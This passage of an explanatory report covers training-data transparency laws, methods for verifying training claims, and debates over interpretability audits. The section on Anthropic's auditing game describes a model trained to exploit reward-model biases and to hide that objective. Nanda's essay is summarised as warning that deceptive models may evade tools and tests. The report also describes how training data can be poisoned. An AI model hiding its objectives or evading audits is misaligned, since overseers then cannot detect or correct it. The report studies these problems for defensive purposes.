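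By early December, the only publicly known enforcement was questioning, and no fines had been reported for missing training summaries. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while campaign groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the public summary correctly, but it will not examine whether the developer used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Even under strict enforcement, authors who believe that a company used their books would still have to prove it in a national court.

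### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post information about their training data on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the law lists twelve topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

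Developers must also give the number of data points, though they may use ranges, and describe any data cleaning and any use of synthetic data. Unlike the EU, California doesn't provide a form or ask for a list of websites. AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

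xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It makes three constitutional claims, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists. The first is that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The second is that it takes the company's property by destroying its trade secrets, and the third is that it is too vague to follow.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains. The wiki therefore overstates the decision by calling it the first by a federal court to uphold a state AI transparency law.

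xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that it had an important interest in informing the public, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that users need information that a few large companies now control.

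The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Its judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decision, and even if California wins this appeal, the main case will remain undecided. Meanwhile, developers have to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to do so in mid-2026, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law.

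### Laws about safety plans

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and notify the state within 15 days of a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble SB 53, shortens that deadline to 72 hours. A company could comply with both laws without naming a single dataset or explaining how it trained the model. Compute matters mainly because it determines which companies the laws cover.

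The United States has no federal law on training transparency. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, is the bill that would have the most direct effect. A copyright holder who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could obtain a subpoena for records that identify the work. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. The bill would help copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work, but it would do little for researchers who want to know how a model learned something. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

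### What a researcher would still need

Apertus's public summary, the best of the five that Blankvoort and colleagues graded, shows which large datasets the developers used and what kinds of text they contain. This information may help a researcher suggest why the model gives a certain answer, but it isn't enough to test that explanation.

| Question | In the public summary | In the documentation for EU regulators | What a researcher would need |
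|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents led to this answer? | Large public datasets and the biggest websites | Origin, selection and number of data points | The documents, and the parameters for computing gradients |
| Would a different order of examples have changed it? | Nothing | A description of the training method | The exact order, random seeds, settings and optimizer state |
| When did the behaviour first appear? | The date of the newest data | Total training time | Checkpoints |
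| Did reinforcement learning reward it? | The models that generated synthetic data | What the developer designed the model to optimise | The environments, attempts and scores |
| Which features inside the model produced it? | Nothing | Architecture and number of parameters | The parameters, or access to activations |

Two models with the same public summary could still behave differently, because the order of the training examples, random starting values, learning rates and reinforcement learning can each change the result. The public form doesn't require developers to describe any of these in detail.

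Researchers have been better able to trace a model's behaviour to types of data, such as the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' study, than to single documents. The share of each type could therefore be quite informative, but the EU form has no place for an exact breakdown. Adding one would probably help researchers more than extending the list of websites.

Apertus's developers also publish its data and code, which the law doesn't require, so our researcher can go further with it. For most commercial models, she would have only the information in the first column of the table, and even an official with the information in the second column could not run any of the attribution methods.

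Lawmakers often compare data summaries to nutrition labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that data transparency policies tend not to provide the information needed to meet lawmakers' stated goals. The EU summary was written for people with legal rights in the data, so judging it by how well it explains a model is a little unfair. But even a copyright holder may find it inadequate if their website is outside the top 10%.

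### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University and several other institutions compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose, whether or not a law requires it. They score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the compute used in training, and give one point for each indicator it satisfies.

In the edition of December 2025, 13 companies scored 41 on average:

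| Companies | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer, AI21 Labs | 72, 66 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon | 46, 41, 39 |
| OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta | 35, 32, 31 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 26, 18 |
| Midjourney, xAI | 14, 14 |

The average had risen from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 before this 17-point drop. The drop is not a direct measure of increased secrecy, because the researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored below average. But some companies in both editions scored much lower, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

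Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Only IBM gave enough information for outsiders to reproduce its training data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the information the index covers on energy use, carbon emissions and water use. These companies now have to document compute and energy use for EU regulators, so some of the missing information should exist, although the public won't see it.

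Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released widely used open-weight models, but none scored above 32. A researcher can look for features in such a model but can't trace them back to the training data.

### Trade secrets

xAI's main objection to AB 2013 is that the selection and use of training data are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from its lawsuit. This is a serious objection to publishing everything. Good data can improve a model greatly, and a rival who knew the exact mixture could copy the result without paying for the experiments that led to it.

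Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to a high-level summary. Competitors learn very little from the fact that a company used news articles and computer code, because nearly all of them do the same. CAIDP adds that much of what xAI wants to protect is personal data and copyrighted material that the company obtained from other people. A company may still have a secret in how it selected and combined such material, but that would justify withholding its methods more than a list of the materials.

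How detailed that list should be is debatable. The French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, the CSPLA (2024), concluded that the EU law leaves room for a list of protected content, but the Commission chose a less detailed form. Its tiered system gives the public a summary, companies that use the model somewhat more detail, and regulators the most. This largely answers the trade-secret objection, if regulators keep the documents safe.

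### Lawsuits and attacks

Developers also fear that a disclosure will be used against them in court. The Law Society of Ireland suggests that the EU summary could expose them to claims in other countries. The law's supporters can reply that it is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and that a company that had permission to use its data has much less to fear. The risk of lawsuits still gives companies a reason to be vague, especially while courts disagree about when training on copyrighted works is legal.

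Lawsuits can force a company to reveal more than a summary does, but the answers aren't always convincing. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others (Atkins, 2026, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

Detailed lists of sources could also help people tamper with future training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some datasets list the addresses of images on expired web domains. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of a 400-million-image dataset. That attack used a public list of exact addresses, whereas the EU form asks only for domain names, which are less useful to an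 attacker. A developer can reduce the risk further by checking that a page has not changed since it was first collected.

SB 53 allows companies to remove details from their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The same approach could work for disclosures about training data.

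### What compliance costs

The European Commission's official cost estimate for the AI Act doesn't cover these duties, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

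Most developers can probably afford the public summary. If filling in the six pages took 200 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $20,000, which is about 0.2% of the estimated compute cost of pretraining Apertus 70B but 6% of the cost of Steerling's main training run. Finding out where the data came from could cost far more if the developer had not kept records.

The EU exempts models below its compute guideline from these duties, asks small companies for fewer domain names, and does not require technical documentation for most open models. Three of the four labelled summaries in January came from a start-up and two open collaborations, all with far less money than the leading companies. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded companies should therefore be able to produce them too. This argument is convincing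 for the public summary. A large company has more datasets and more lawyers to consult, but it has to prepare the longer technical documentation anyway, so much of the work should already be done.

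## Checking claims about training, and proposals to require interpretability

A developer may give an incomplete or false account of how it trained a model, for example by omitting a dataset or describing a training run that never took place. Anyone who uses that account to explain the model's behaviour will explain it wrongly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an outsider, the verifier, check a training history without repeating the whole run.

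### Retraining a sample of the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a protocol based on the checkpoints that developers already save:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer combines these hashes with a random number to produce the seed for the starting parameters and the data order.
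2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms that the starting parameters and data order match it.
4. The verifier runs quick tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints.
5. The verifier retrains a few segments, starting each from its first checkpoint, and compares the results with the developer's.

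Without the seed, someone could invent a training history after the fact by claiming that training started from parameters close to the finished model's, or by writing documents designed to push the parameters towards those values. The seed makes this hard because changing one document then changes the order of all the others, so the checkpoints no longer fit the data.

An honest rerun doesn't give exactly the same parameters, because of rounding differences on GPUs. The verifier therefore measures

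error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average distance moved

where W is the developer's checkpoint at the end of the segment and Ŵ is the verifier's. The denominator averages how far the parameters moved in the two runs. If they moved 10 units in each and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. Several reruns of the same segment show how much error the hardware causes, and the verifier sets the limit just above that. A limit that is too low would lead to false accusations, while one that is too high would give cheats room.

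*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a method for removing this noise so that an auditor can reproduce the run, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. In one small test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5.

### What the quick tests catch

The quick tests in Choi and colleagues' protocol rely on the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just read. For each document they compute

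memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

This number is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, and then falls. The pattern appeared in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Testing 1% of the documents was enough to detect it.

They then tried to fool the test with faked checkpoints. When they averaged two real checkpoints to make a fake one, the pattern disappeared. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the parameters jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. The test could also estimate the share of declared documents that a developer had skipped.

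Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test documents it has never seen. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one training segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the parameters moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining it exposed the mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

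The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each one the verifier retrained would add another 5.6%. With shorter segments, each check would take less compute but cover less of the run. Checking 20 segments at random would find at least one that had been tampered with about 88% of the time if the developer had tampered with a tenth of them, but 2% of the time if it had tampered with one in 1,000.

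The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which strongly affects how today's assistants behave, because the seed depends on data that exists before training. The verifier needs suitable hardware and permission to see the developer's data and parameters. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and do not claim to have proved them secure.

### Keeping a record of every update

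Two systems from 2026 make it harder to prepare for the check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a single hash that commits it to all the checkpoints from one epoch, or pass through the data. An unpredictable public number then determines which segments the verifier will rerun. The trainer can delete the other checkpoints, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints plus the selected segments. This would save little space for a language model trained on most of its text only once, since almost the whole run would be a single epoch.

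In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of waiting for checkpoints. For each update, their software hashes the batch of data and makes a fingerprint of the parameters by multiplying each weight matrix by a smaller, fixed matrix. They prove that an edit confined to a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The software adds each record to a signed chain and replays a random sample of updates.

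In their largest test, on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same overhead applied to the $740 million frontier run estimated earlier, the records would cost up to $140 million, though this estimate extrapolates a long way from an experiment on two GPUs.

With 1% of updates replayed, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the levels that earlier work had found sufficient to poison a model. The memorisation test did poorly on added data, as Choi and colleagues had said it would. But Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run. If the software replays each update with probability p, its chance of replaying at least one of k altered updates is

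1 − (1 − p)^k

If each training update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one altered update is 95% when 300 are altered, but only 1% when one is. A developer could therefore try to put all its secret documents into a single large batch, although the model might later forget them.

The fast version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's output or modify the program undetected. This may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but a large company or a government would have more money and more reason to break the scrambling.

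### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer carried out a training update correctly without revealing the data or parameters. The developer first publishes commitments, short codes that prevent it from changing the data or parameters later. It then expresses the update as equations over whole numbers, which the verifier checks by asking random questions.

For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, many systems use the sumcheck protocol. It checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number, and a developer with a false total has almost no chance of answering consistently to the end. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so the developer instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

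Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while many proofs need numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values totalled about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the software had to handle the layers one at a time to fit the work on one GPU.

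The largest language models whose training updates have been proved correct appear to have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both prove updates for low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. *zkDL* (2023) proved updates to all the parameters, but for a much smaller network.

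In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the full training of a language model impractical because it takes too much computation. In their system, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The developer can't tune the model to those texts in advance, and the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training. But the proof doesn't show which data the developer used for training. The reported proof timings are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, not measurements of one complete proof.

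| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | One full update | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One low-rank update | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One low-rank update on a single example | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments |
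| Liang and colleagues | A checkpoint's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, not counting commitments |

The times come from different networks, hardware and kinds of proof, so they can't be used to rank the systems. More recently, Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds to prove one low-rank update of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Taotao Wang co-wrote both this study and Liao and colleagues' paper, so the newer study isn't a fully independent check on the earlier one.

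Proving 10,000 updates at 327 seconds each would take about 908 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. A company that fine-tunes a model for a hospital could afford that. Xia and colleagues say a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. Pretraining OLMo 3 32B cost an estimated $1.7 million, so proving it at that ratio would cost about $1.7 billion. The ratio comes from low-rank fine-tuning and could be higher for full training.

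A developer could also prove everything about its declared training run without disclosing another one. For example, an undeclared model might have written some of the training text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design, so far only schematic, for a device that taps a computing cluster's network connections. A verifier could later use the captured traffic to check for undeclared work.

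### Anthropic's auditing game

Even a complete and accurate training history doesn't show what the model learned. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether people who weren't involved in a model's training could find out its objective.

The researchers gave a Claude model a hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just the specific behaviors it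 was trained to produce.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. Three teams could use the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and examined latents from a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed.

This is good evidence that access helps an auditor, but only one team went without it. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data was probably unusually helpful, because it contained documents that described the biases in plain language. If a model picked up a bad objective through reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents to find.

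In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer compared eight auditing techniques. Sparse autoencoders could give useful clues without any search of the training data. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation was much simpler and could also give useful clues. The model's training to keep the secret applied mainly to its role as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the secret when writing as the user. Because knowing the answer gives an auditor a big advantage, the blind game is a better guide to how an audit would go.

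The game also depended on an honest developer, because Anthropic gave three teams the data it had actually used. A company with something to hide could remove the incriminating documents first, leaving the auditors with only the parameters. Checks like Choi and colleagues' could help detect this, since retraining a segment without those documents should not reproduce the developer's checkpoint.

### Audits by agreement

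In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for an outside organisation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

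OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and rail industries have long used them.

None of these commitments guarantees access to training records. An embedded evaluator might see every checkpoint or only the finished model, and an external auditor might check whether a company follows its own procedures without examining the training data. A safety case could rest entirely on tests of behaviour. An auditor would need the parameters and the training data to repeat what the successful teams did in the auditing game, and would also need the checkpoints and their order to check the training history.

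### Funding interpretability or requiring it

The best-known appeal for more interpretability research is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan, which would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027. He worries that very powerful systems may be built before such a scan exists. He therefore asks other companies to assign more people to interpretability, and supports export controls on chips partly because they might allow more time for the research.

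Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because the methods were too immature for anyone to say what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

The US government's *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) also proposes funding interpretability research. It recommends a programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems and their resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Science Foundation. The plan makes interpretability a federal research priority but sets no budget for it, and it doesn't make a model's release depend on the results.

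A release requirement would need a test that a developer can fail. A report on the model's features would be a poor test, since a company could label thousands of features without finding anything important. A regulator could instead have outsiders plant objectives in copies of the model and count how many the developer's auditors find. That would test the auditors' skill without prescribing a method. A high score would still be weak evidence that the auditors could find objectives nobody planted, which may be harder to find.

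### The case against relying on it

Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that interpretability research is unlikely to deliver the certainty some of its supporters want. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a deceptive plan could be in that part. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but finding none doesn't prove its absence. A very capable model might also learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have comparable weaknesses, since a model may recognise a test and behave well.

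He concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods. Suppose an interpretability tool and a behavioural test each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 4% of deceptive models get past both. If the models that fool one also tend to fool the other, as many as 20% could get past both. Interpretability is attractive as a second check because it can fail for different reasons than a behavioural test does. A model that behaves perfectly in a test may still have activations that show it recognised the test.

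Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They point to a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In one example, researchers spent months trying to explain how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answered multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Google DeepMind's decision to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

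They think the failures all happen because a model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and nobody should expect to compress its behaviour into an account of its smallest parts. They would rather work from the top down, finding patterns across many activations that correspond to something like honesty and learning to control those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering.

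Their history is fair, and their argument from complexity is close to Lillicrap and Kording's. The argument is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation, but many of the questions people ask are much narrower. Lindsey and colleagues didn't need to explain all of Claude to show that it used Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. The Russian replies are an even better example, because descriptions of a few activations led researchers to the faulty training data.

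Researchers who start at the top also face the hardest problem, because a pattern that tracks honesty in experiments may track something else in a new situation. They may have to look at smaller parts of the model to find out. The two approaches already overlap. Gurnee and colleagues began with directions for whole words, then swapped them to test how the model used them.

Both essays are strong arguments against a law that would approve a model because an interpretability tool found nothing wrong, but much weaker arguments against funding interpretability research. Nanda does this research himself, and Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly want the money to go to different methods. A government that wanted to act now could require developers to keep their checkpoints and training data and let qualified auditors use them, which would be useful whichever methods turn out to work.
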